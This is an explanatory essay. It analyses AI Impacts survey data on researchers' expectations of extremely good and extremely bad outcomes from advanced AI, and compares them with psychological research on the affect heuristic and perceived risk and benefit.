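# Why AI researchers expect both extreme benefits and extreme harms from advanced AI

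## The survey pattern and the psychological finding it seems to contradict

Many machine learning researchers think advanced AI could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly for humanity. The main evidence comes from a recurring survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of those who answered the question on long-run effects, 64% gave a probability above zero to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

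Psychologists have found that people tend to rate the technologies and everyday activities they consider riskier as less beneficial. If AI researchers judged AI this way, enthusiasts would see little danger and worriers would see little use. It is not obvious why many would instead see a chance of both extremes. Either AI researchers judge their own technology in an unusual way, or the two findings concern different things and only look opposed.

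### The survey question

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists the 2023 survey as one of four rounds, with the others in 2016, 2022 and 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

The question about long-run effects assumes that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore exists as soon as people could build such machines, even if every office and factory still employs humans. A system that writes software better than any programmer but cannot wire a house would not qualify.

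Respondents then had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, whatever they thought of its chances, and say "how positive or negative" they expected its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes, whose full wording appears in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023):

- "extremely good", for which the question gave rapid growth in human flourishing as its example
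- "on balance good"
- "more or less neutral"
- "on balance bad"
- "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction

This five-outcome question asks what would follow if HLMI were built, so even a researcher who thinks it is centuries away, or doubts that anyone will ever build it, has to answer. The probability a respondent gives to extinction is therefore not the same as the probability that AI will in fact cause extinction. Respondents can also spread their belief over all five outcomes instead of picking the most likely one, so the same person can be counted both among those who take extinction seriously and among those who take flourishing seriously.

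Joint expectation here means that one respondent gives a non-trivial probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. The 64% is a loose measure of this because it counts someone who gave each outcome 1%, and so thinks both are remote, the same as someone who gave each 40%, and so thinks one or the other will probably happen. Any stricter threshold would give the same share or a smaller one.

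### The affect heuristic

The usual explanation for the pattern in risk research is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks or benefits by their overall feeling that it is good or bad. Psychologists call this feeling "affect." Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* that the shortcut saves time and effort and works well enough in many situations.

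How dangerous nuclear power is depends on things like reactor design, the record of past accidents and the handling of waste. How useful it is depends on how much electricity the plants produce, at what price, and what would replace them. Someone could study the evidence on one question for a year without learning much about the other. But a person who feels uneasy at the mention of a reactor quickly concludes, without looking anything up, that the risk is high and the benefit can't be worth it. A neighbour who associates the same reactor with clean air and clever engineering decides just as quickly that the risk is low and the benefit is high. Across these two people, higher perceived risk goes with lower perceived benefit.

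Experiments as well as correlations support this account. In one experiment that Skagerlund and colleagues describe, favourable information about an activity led people to rate it as both more beneficial and less risky.

The pattern is suspicious because there is little reason to expect it from actual risks and benefits. Skagerlund and colleagues note that the two should often be independent or even rise together, and they give nuclear power as an example of something people ought to judge both risky and beneficial. Risks and benefits might rise together because a single property often causes both. For example, a drug strong enough to stop a disease is strong enough to do damage elsewhere in the body. People also tend to give up activities that are dangerous and do them no good, but they keep doing surgery, despite its dangers, because it helps. The very risky activities that a society keeps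 should therefore include a fair number of very useful ones.

Some things are both dangerous and useless, and it is not a mistake to judge them so. The affect heuristic becomes a plausible explanation when the same inverse pattern between perceived risk and benefit appears across dozens of largely unrelated items, far more regularly than their real properties would explain.

The risks and benefits of HLMI seem to share a source. Machines that outperform people at every task could run a medical laboratory or a weapons programme, and the definition of HLMI does not specify which they would do. Someone reasoning from the definition alone might well assign probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The survey percentages alone cannot establish whether the researchers reasoned this way.

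### Dread or reasoning

Researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe made headlines in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, then wrote that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The survey is the standard point of comparison for such estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the researchers' answers as a benchmark for chatbots' estimates, and describes the possibility of extinction as having moved from the margins into mainstream scientific and policy debate. But Scientific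 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey.

The estimates a legislator cites are expert evidence, though perhaps weak evidence, only if they come from reasoning about what such machines could do rather than from the researchers' mood.

A sceptic could argue that the percentages researchers give for the worst outcome reflect their mood. Nobody has ever watched a society build HLMI, so researchers have no past cases to count and, with little evidence to go on, fall back on how the prospect feels. A machine that outdoes people at everything is unsettling to picture, and years of films and warnings have made it more so. Psychologists have found that evoking negative feelings increases the risks people perceive. According to this dread argument, researchers feel dread first and then put a number on it. The argument does not require anyone to be dishonest or foolish,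 since people who rely on a feeling usually experience it as a judgment about the thing itself.

The joint expectation of extreme benefits and extreme harms looks like evidence against the dread argument. If dread works as the affect heuristic describes, it should raise a researcher's estimate of harm and lower their estimate of benefit, leaving little probability on very good outcomes. Yet a majority of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. They appear to have judged the two questions separately, as one would hope from people reasoning about a powerful technology whose use is still open. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *AI Impacts Survey*, where he calls a highly uncertain distribution wise and says that expecting a middling or neutral outcome makes little sense.

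Another reply to the dread argument does not depend on joint expectation. Even if feelings shape the estimates, the respondents' overall feeling about AI is more likely to be warm than fearful. They chose to spend their careers on it, presumably find it interesting, and in many cases owe it their income. Under the affect heuristic, a warm feeling raises the estimate of benefit and lowers the estimate of risk. So if the heuristic has influenced these researchers, their catastrophe estimates are lower than they would be without it.

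*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives this reply a little support. It warns that selection effects may leave expert surveys with too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Optimism about what a field can achieve is not quite the same as fondness for it, but the two probably go together often enough to give the reply some initial plausibility.

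### Three questions in one puzzle

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from conflating three separate questions. The first is whether the same person gives weight to both extremes, which is what joint expectation describes and what the 64% roughly measures. The second is whether researchers who expect more good expect less harm. Answering that requires a correlation across many respondents, which cannot be calculated from the number who gave weight to both extremes. The third is whether any of the estimates is accurate.

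A few invented survey responses show why the answer can be yes both to the question about single minds and to the question about differences between people. The table leaves out the three middle outcomes, which take up the rest of each person's 100%, and adds two quantities. Balance is the probability a respondent gives to the extremely good outcome minus the probability given to the extremely bad one, and measures which way the respondent leans. Spread is the sum of the two probabilities, and measures how much of the respondent's belief is at the extremes.

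| Invented respondent | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | +25 | 35 |
| B | 20% | 15% | +5 | 35 |
| C | 10% | 25% | −15 | 35 |
| D | 10% | 5% | +5 | 15 |
| E | 20% | 10% | +10 | 30 |
| F | 40% | 20% | +20 | 60 |

All six people show joint expectation, so a survey of only A, B and C and a survey of only D, E and F would both find that 100% of respondents gave weight to both extremes. But the two surveys would find opposite relationships between expected good and expected harm. Among A, B and C, each step down in expected good comes with a step up in expected harm, which is the inverse pattern from risk research. Among D, E and F, the two rise together.

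A, B and C agree on how likely an extreme outcome is but disagree about which extreme is more likely, so they differ only in balance. D, E and F differ mostly in spread. F thinks HLMI would change nearly everything, for better or worse, while D expects milder effects. In general, when respondents vary more in balance than in spread, those who expect more good tend to expect less harm. When they vary more in spread, those who expect more good tend to expect more harm as well.

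Under the affect heuristic, liking or disliking AI should shift a person's probability towards one end of the scale. It has no direct bearing on how widely that probability is spread, which seems to depend more on how large a change the person thinks HLMI would bring. Two people who both dislike AI could disagree about that. Dread could therefore in principle be tilting every answer in the survey while many respondents still expect both extremes. For example, B might have answered as A did if not for dread, and B still puts 20% on the extremely good outcome.

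A single scale from optimist to pessimist hides all this. On a scale that measured only the balance, B and D would sit at the same point, though B gives the worst outcome three times the probability that D does. In the 2024 preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say more generally that respondents' views are too complex to represent on an axis of optimism against pessimism. AI Impacts had already charted the 2022 answers in two ways, ordered by the probability given to the worst outcome and by overall optimism.

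Even a complete explanation of how researchers arrive at their numbers would not show whether the numbers are right, because someone can make a good estimate by luck while frightened, or reason carefully from a false premise to a bad one. According to the preprint, the respondents are experts in AI with no known unusual skill at forecasting, and it cites research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly. The preprint allows that the average of many noisy guesses can still come fairly close in some settings. But it also treats the disagreement among respondents as a sign of inaccuracy, because when answers lie that far apart, few of them can be near the truth.

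## What AI researchers answered when asked for probabilities

Researchers have answered the five-outcome question in five surveys since 2016. AI Impacts ran four of them, and Zhang and colleagues ran the other in 2019. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022 and 2016, so differences in answers between those rounds are more likely to come from the researchers than from the question.

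In the four surveys up to 2023, the typical respondent gave a modest probability to an extremely good outcome and a smaller one to an extremely bad outcome. Averages don't show how often the same person gave both answers, but Grace and colleagues counted this person by person in 2023.

### Who the respondents were

All five surveys recruited people who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues report that Zhang's team wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine learning conferences, and that 524 (about 20%) took part. AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from the same two conferences. For 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and the number of participants rose from 738 to 2,778. Researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two, so the change probably did not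 distort the comparison between the two years.

Recent publication is a clear, easily applied test of who counts as an AI researcher, but a slightly odd one, since it includes a doctoral student with a single paper and excludes an engineer who trains the largest models at a company that publishes little. Many respondents were fairly new to their subject. The preprint by Grace and colleagues reports that half of those asked in 2023 had spent five years or less in the area of AI they had worked in longest. However, the journal version of the paper found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to the extremely bad outcome.

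The newest round dates from December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the year before. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

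Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented in that group, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits. The effect on the results is hard to guess, since people inside those companies have made some of the strongest warnings about AI and some of the most ambitious promises.

For the 2024 round, Portfolio covers a separate question about extinction but not the five-outcome question, so it cannot show whether expecting both extremes has become more or less common since 2023. The answers are also nearly two years old.

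### Medians and means

The table below gives the answers for the two extreme outcomes. The 2016 medians come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported on AI Impacts' first round. A dash marks a missing mean.

| Survey | Participants | Extremely good, median | Extremely bad, median | Extremely good, mean | Extremely bad, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 20% | 5% | – | – |
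| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 5% | – | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 5% | 23% | 9% |

Newspapers tend to report the median answer for the extremely bad outcome, which was 5%. This means that at least half of the respondents said 5% or more, and at least half said 5% or less. It does not mean that researchers agree on 5%, or that 5% of researchers expect extinction. The median would be 5% if everyone said 5%, but also if just under half said 0%, just under half said 60%, and a few people in between said 5%.

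Answers in 2023 varied widely. About 42% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, while 38% gave it 10% or higher, including one in ten who gave it 25% or higher. Grace and colleagues also charted 800 randomly chosen answers, sorted by overall optimism, which ranged from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic.

Another peculiarity of medians is easiest to see in the full results of *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which cover the 2,704 people who answered this question.

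| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100% because each respondent's five answers had to, but the medians add up to only 75%, so no respondent can have given all five medians. Each median is the middle answer for one outcome, and it will usually come from a different person each time. There may therefore be no "median researcher" who thinks there is a 10% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

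Means are safer to combine. In 2023, respondents gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 32% on average. More than two thirds of that was on the extremely good outcome, which averaged 14 percentage points more than the extremely bad one.

But a minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of this optimism. Half the respondents gave the extremely good outcome a probability of 10% or less, and the overall mean was 23%, so the other half must have averaged at least 36%. The same calculation for the extremely bad outcome gives an average of at least 13% among the more worried half. Both sets of answers have a long tail of high probabilities, and the tail is longer for the good outcome.

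### How the answers changed

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. Grace and colleagues read this as researchers becoming somewhat less optimistic, which seems fair. Over the same period, the share who thought society should prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% to 68%.

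If the 2019 survey is comparable with the others, hope held steady from 2016 to 2019 while the median probability for the extremely bad outcome dropped to 2%. Between 2019 and 2022, hope fell and fear rose. If researchers had come to feel worse about AI overall, the affect heuristic would predict the later change but not the earlier one. Four surveys by two teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a move from 2% to 5% is small enough that a slightly different set of respondents could produce it.

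From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The question received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. With samples this large, chance differences in who answered would typically shift that share by two or three points, so a ten-point drop is unlikely to be noise.

Yet the median stayed at 5% throughout, probably because people answer in round numbers. In 2023 about a fifth of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. When so many answers in the middle of the distribution are identical, many people can raise or lower their estimates without changing the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents were already at 10% or above, so the median would have jumped to 10% if another couple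 of percent of respondents had answered that high. The medians alone don't show the change between the two rounds.

On the separate question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, Portfolio reports that the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because many respondents choose round numbers, a modest shift in opinion would be enough to double the median.

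The drop between 2022 and 2023 is surprising. AI Impacts finished collecting the 2022 answers in early August, before the release of ChatGPT, and collected the next set in October 2023. In those fourteen months, the public discovered chatbots, and two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI. Researchers also moved the date by which they gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible from 2060 to 2047. If public alarm directly influenced people's estimates, as the dread argument suggests, the probability of the worst outcome should have gone up.

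This counts weakly against the dread argument. A defender could reply that researchers' excitement about AI in 2023 outweighed the alarm caused by the open letters, but that should have raised the mean probability of the extremely good outcome. Grace and colleagues found that the average probability on the extremes, good and bad combined, fell slightly. Respondents moved some probability towards the middle of the scale, which seems to reflect a change in how dramatic they expected HLMI to be more than a simple change of mood.

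### Hope and fear in the same answer

The figures so far don't show how many people expect both extremes. A median of 10% for one extreme and 5% for the other doesn't imply that most researchers give some weight to both, and an invented example shows how wrong that inference can be.

Two groups can have the same median and mean answers even if everyone in one group gives weight to both extremes and only one person in the other does. Suppose 101 people answer the question, and all of them give 10% to the extremely good outcome and 5% to the extremely bad one. In a second group of 101, fifty people give 20% to extremely good and 0% to extremely bad, another fifty give 0% to extremely good and 10% to extremely bad, and the last person gives 10% and 5%. In both groups, the median and mean are 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad.

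In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and at least half gave the extremely good one at least a 10% chance. The share who did both could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. Narrowing that range requires counting from the individual answers.

Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. They also split respondents by overall leaning. Net optimists, who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, made up 68% of the total, and 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely good outcome.

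The 5% threshold makes these percentages more informative than the 64%, but they are easy to misread because each is a share of a different group. By multiplication, about 33% of all respondents are net optimists who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least 5%, more than half of those who did are net optimists, who think AI is more likely to turn out well than badly.

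A researcher can consistently expect advanced AI to turn out well and still see a serious risk of catastrophe. For example, a researcher could assign 25% to an extremely good outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 35% to one that is good on balance, 20% to a neutral one, 12% to one that is bad on balance and 8% to an extremely bad one. That researcher is an optimist, with 60% on good outcomes and 20% on bad ones, but also thinks there is about a one in twelve chance of something like human extinction if HLMI exists.

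AI Impacts summarized the results by writing that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI, and that high hopes and dire concerns usually occur together. The results support the claim that confident pessimists are rare. Respondents who were not net optimists made up 32% of the total, and some of those were evenly balanced, so net pessimists who gave the extremely good outcome less than 5% can be at most about 13% of all respondents. But the claim about optimists is too strong. Just over half of the net optimists, or about 35% of all respondents, gave the extremely bad outcome less than 5%. Some of them may have worried about milder harms, but they seem fairly confident that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe.

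The joint figures also don't show whether people who expect more good expect less harm. They imply that about 78% of respondents who were not net optimists gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of net optimists. But part of that gap comes from how net optimists are defined, since giving a high probability to the extremely bad outcome makes it harder to qualify as one.

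Grace and colleagues also mention a 2023 survey that used a single scale. The Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". About 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. The 72% is close to the 68% who were net optimists in the AI Impacts survey, so the two groups may well have held similar views. But a professor who chose "somewhat optimistic" could not also report, say, an 8% chance of extinction.

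Respondents' views on the speed of AI research were also mixed. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Although 58% of respondents had given the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, only 35% chose a slower pace, while 38% chose a faster one and 27% the current speed. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, slower and faster tied at 34% each. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, which 70% in 2023 wanted society to prioritize more. People who saw only danger in AI would presumably have chosen a slower pace, so many respondents seem to want both the benefits of AI and more work on its potentially deadly risks, though some may simply doubt that slowing down would help.

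### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 15% of those invited took the survey, a rate in line with other expert surveys, according to the preprint. The median response rate across 199 surveys in one analysis was 26%, and the rate falls as the invitation list grows, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. The 2024 round had a response rate of 10%, about what one would expect for its size.

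Even with an ordinary response rate, a survey's results can be skewed if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But they could compare only characteristics known for everyone on the list, so the comparison can't rule out that the 85% who didn't reply have different views on human extinction.

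Among respondents, 64% gave weight to both extremes. If fewer than about 47% of non-responders would have done the same, this would be a minority view among all the researchers AI Impacts contacted. A gap of that size between the two groups is plausible. But the view would be rare only if the groups differed greatly. Even if non-responders were only half as likely to hold it, the share among all the researchers contacted would still be about 37%.

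The most likely bias is perhaps that researchers who expect advanced AI to make a moderate difference, as most inventions do, were less likely to reply. Because they find the subject overblown, they have the least reason to spend time on a questionnaire about it. Critics of such surveys tend to suspect that frightened researchers are keener to reply, and one could equally suspect enthusiasts, but both groups think advanced AI would be a very big deal. If the moderates stayed away, the survey would overstate the probability of both extremes and the number of people who expect both, even if nobody was especially hopeful or afraid.

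Concern about catastrophe seems to extend beyond the people who answer AI Impacts' surveys. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the neighbouring field of computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues also describe, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The comparison is loose because the question was different and only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population answered, a response rate of about 5% that leaves even more room for the same kind of bias.

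The preprint states that participants who had thought more about AI risks "seem to give higher numbers". However, two of its tables conflict on how these participants' estimates compare with everyone else's, so the size of the difference, and perhaps its existence, is in doubt. A sharp difference would be some evidence about whether the numbers come from reasoning or from a first reaction.

Even a solid difference would be hard to interpret. Thinking about AI risk may lead people to conclude that it is larger than they had assumed, but people who already find it frightening are also more likely to read about it. A survey that asks everyone only once cannot show which came first.

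## Studies of perceived risk and benefit for other technologies

Experiments can show cause and effect better than a one-off survey because the experimenter changes one thing and measures what else changes. Psychologists have run such experiments on nuclear power, food preservatives and other familiar hazards. The results show fairly clearly that changing someone's judgment of risk can change their judgment of benefit, but much less clearly whether a feeling connects the two.

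### Two early studies that seem to disagree

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies ranging from vaccinations to handguns. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the tasks and wording as close to the originals as they could.

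Each participant in the repeat study judged either the risks or the benefits of all 30 items. Those judging benefits ranked the items, gave the least beneficial one a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so an item twice as beneficial got a 20. They had to count jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignore any harm: "Your job is to assess the gross benefits, not the net benefits". Those judging risks had to consider the chance of dying and ignore any benefits.

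In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues found "little systematic relationship" between perceived risks and perceived benefits. Later papers nevertheless cite their study as evidence for the inverse link. For example, *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) lists it among the studies in which greater perceived benefit went with lower perceived risk for many hazards. The average scores from the 2013 repeat of the study suggest how both descriptions could be fair.

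| Item | Benefit score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 62 | 20 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 |
| Fire fighting | 59 | 56 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 17 |
| Spray cans | 18 | 23 |

Vaccinations, antibiotics, handguns and smoking follow the inverse pattern. But people scored nuclear power and fire fighting high on both risk and benefit, and food colouring and spray cans low on both. Across all 30 items, the two average scores are practically unrelated. Their correlation is about +0.06, on a scale from −1 (one falls in step as the other rises) to +1 (they rise in step). Without handguns and smoking, the correlation is about +0.27.

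*Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* reports similarly mixed results from 159 people who judged 15 health-related items. Higher perceived risk went with higher perceived benefit for some items and with lower perceived benefit for others.

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit held on two different measures. The link was also associated with a person's overall opinion of the item. As Finucane and colleagues describe the result, people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

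The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if people based their opinions of a technology on its risks and benefits. Someone may like railways because they have already decided that trains are safe and useful. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing people's feelings, or at least how much they rely on them.

### Judging against the clock

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people can consult a feeling faster than they can weigh evidence. If feelings produce the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, then hurrying people should strengthen it.

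They asked 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and cigarettes, on seven-point scales for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen counted down 5.2 seconds, then the computer flashed a warning and beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked.

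There are three ways to calculate the correlation between risk and benefit from these ratings, and their results differ greatly. The first uses each item's average ratings to see whether items rated riskier are also rated less beneficial. The second looks for the same pattern within each student's ratings. The third takes a single item, such as cars, and tests whether students who rate it as riskier also rate it as less beneficial.

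| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Across items, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across items within one student, averaged over students | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across students for one item, averaged over items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

As predicted, all three correlations were more negative under time pressure, but the correlation across average ratings barely changed, and the difference in the correlation within students was on the border of statistical significance. The correlation across students changed most clearly. It was significantly negative for 13 of the 23 items among students under time pressure, but for only two among the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was +0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it.

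A few items went the other way. Students who saw more risk in mobile phones tended to see less benefit in them, but this tendency was slightly weaker under time pressure. The result for any single item is weak evidence, because a correlation calculated from fewer than 30 people can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

The gap between −0.75 and −0.12 in the unhurried group matters more here than the effect of time pressure. Nearly all the students agreed that cigarettes are dangerous and do little good, and that solar power is safe and useful. This agreement produces a strong negative correlation across items even if people who see more risk than others in a particular item don't see less benefit in it. Whether AI researchers who expect more good expect less harm is a question about differences between people over one technology, so the weak correlation of −0.12 is more relevant.

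Many of these single-item correlations were weaker than those Alhakami and Slovic had found. Finucane and colleagues suggested that the earlier participants, who rated the items as part of a longer experiment, had hurried without being told to. The earlier participants were also American, and Australians may see some of the hazards differently.

The experiment also compared very fast judgments with only slightly slower ones. The hurried students took about 101 seconds to make 23 risk ratings and the others about 127, or roughly 4.4 and 5.5 seconds per rating. If one extra second weakens the link this much, an hour of thought might remove it, or part of it might remain however long people think. The experiment doesn't show which, and neither group resembles someone who has thought about a technology for years.

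### Information about risk or benefit alone

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues tried to change the students' feelings directly. They asked students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The paper reports 213 students in one place, but the four groups it describes add up to 219.

The students then read a short text about each technology and rated everything again. One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. For example, the high-risk text on nuclear power described radioactive waste and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The high-benefit text described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that doesn't depend on imported oil.

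Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power has a good safety record, the students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text didn't cover benefits. If they had judged risks and benefits separately, they would have had little reason to change their benefit ratings.

Three technologies and four kinds of text made twelve combinations. In ten of them, the average rating of the attribute the text didn't describe (risk or benefit) moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives.

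Individual answers were less consistent. The 219 students made 657 pairs of before-and-after judgments, and the text shifted the rating it was meant to shift in only half of them. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The evidence for the effect is that 45% is well above 23%, but the other rating did not move as predicted in most of these cases.

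The readers who moved the opposite way may have had a good reason. After learning that nuclear power is more dangerous than they had thought, they might have concluded that it must also be more useful, because otherwise the government would have closed the plants.

### A larger replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment using the same texts with 1,552 people, half American and half British. They did so partly because most of the other evidence was correlational and at least one study had not found the inverse link.

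The table gives the average change in the rating that each text left out.

| The text claimed that | Rating left out | Predicted change | Actual change, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The effect appeared in three of the four cases and was modest. Texts that bluntly described dangers, such as radioactive waste and reactor accidents, lowered the average benefit rating by only about one point out of ten.

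Efendic and colleagues also report much stronger correlations of −0.87 for the American sample and −0.84 for the British one. Each comes from twelve data points, one for every combination of text and technology. They show that when a text raised the average rating of either risk or benefit, the average rating of the other usually fell, but they don't measure how closely an individual person links the two.

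The low-benefit texts failed again, although they did persuade people that the benefits were lower. Efendic and colleagues suggest that disappointing news about benefits may not provoke much emotion. They also suggest that people may know that technologies of little use are rarely very dangerous. If so, at least some participants were reasoning about how risk and benefit are really related when they gave their ratings.

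The American participants also rated how pleasant they felt at the time. The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit was somewhat stronger among those in a better mood, which suggests that feelings play some role. But earlier researchers had found that a bad mood strengthens the link. Few of the participants felt bad, so the replication can't show which finding is right.

### Different raters and a longer list

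Someone who rates both the risk and the benefit of smoking may adjust the second answer to fit the first. Skagerlund and colleagues tested whether this adjustment produces the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit. They recruited 602 Swedes aged 19 to 35 and asked a third to rate only the risks of 64 activities, a third to rate only the benefits, and the rest to rate both.

The correlation between average ratings of risk and benefit was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when different people rated each. The inverse link therefore appears even when people don't see both questions.

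This result is hard to reconcile with the correlation of about +0.06 in the 2013 repeat of the League of Women Voters study, which also had different people rate risk and benefit. The choice of items probably explains much of the difference. The Swedish list had cocaine, ecstasy, shoplifting and cheating on a partner at one end, and resting, reading and drinking water at the other. When Skagerlund and colleagues gave almost the same questionnaire to a group of students, cocaine scored 6.22 out of 7 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, while reading scored 1.42 for risk and 6.10 for benefit.

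Those ratings seem accurate. Real risks and benefits might rise together among the activities a society accepts, but the list also includes cocaine and shoplifting, which a society tries to stop. Including them creates an inverse correlation that doesn't depend on people's feelings. Skagerlund and colleagues found the weakest correlation, −0.35, among recreational activities.

The instructions also differed, which may have contributed to the gap. The American participants had to ignore either the risks or the benefits and think about society as a whole, while the Swedish participants gave their own view of each activity.

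The 41 students also took several mental tests, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Students who did better on these puzzles tended to have a weaker inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit in their own ratings. The correlation between the test score and the weakness of the link was 0.44, and 0.32 after controlling for general intelligence.

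If this holds up, people who habitually check their first thoughts rely less on the affect heuristic. AI researchers presumably do better than most on puzzles of this kind, so the heuristic might influence them less. But the study had only 41 students, Skagerlund and colleagues ran many tests without a firm prediction for each, and the result was only just statistically significant after allowing for intelligence (p = 0.043). They advise caution themselves. The link was weaker in the more reflective students, but all 41 students had a negative correlation between their risk and benefit ratings.

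### Explanations that don't need feelings

People asked about the benefits of something may report what is left after they subtract the risks. Someone might rate motorcycles low on benefit because of the crashes, while accepting that they are a cheap and enjoyable way to get around. Finucane and colleagues saw that this could explain Alhakami and Slovic's earlier results, and designed the time-pressure experiment partly to rule it out. Subtraction takes thought, so if this explanation were right, hurrying people should have weakened the link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit.

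The experiment is evidence against this explanation, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because many people already have a view on whether motorcycles are worth the danger. They can recall that view at least as quickly as they can consult a feeling.

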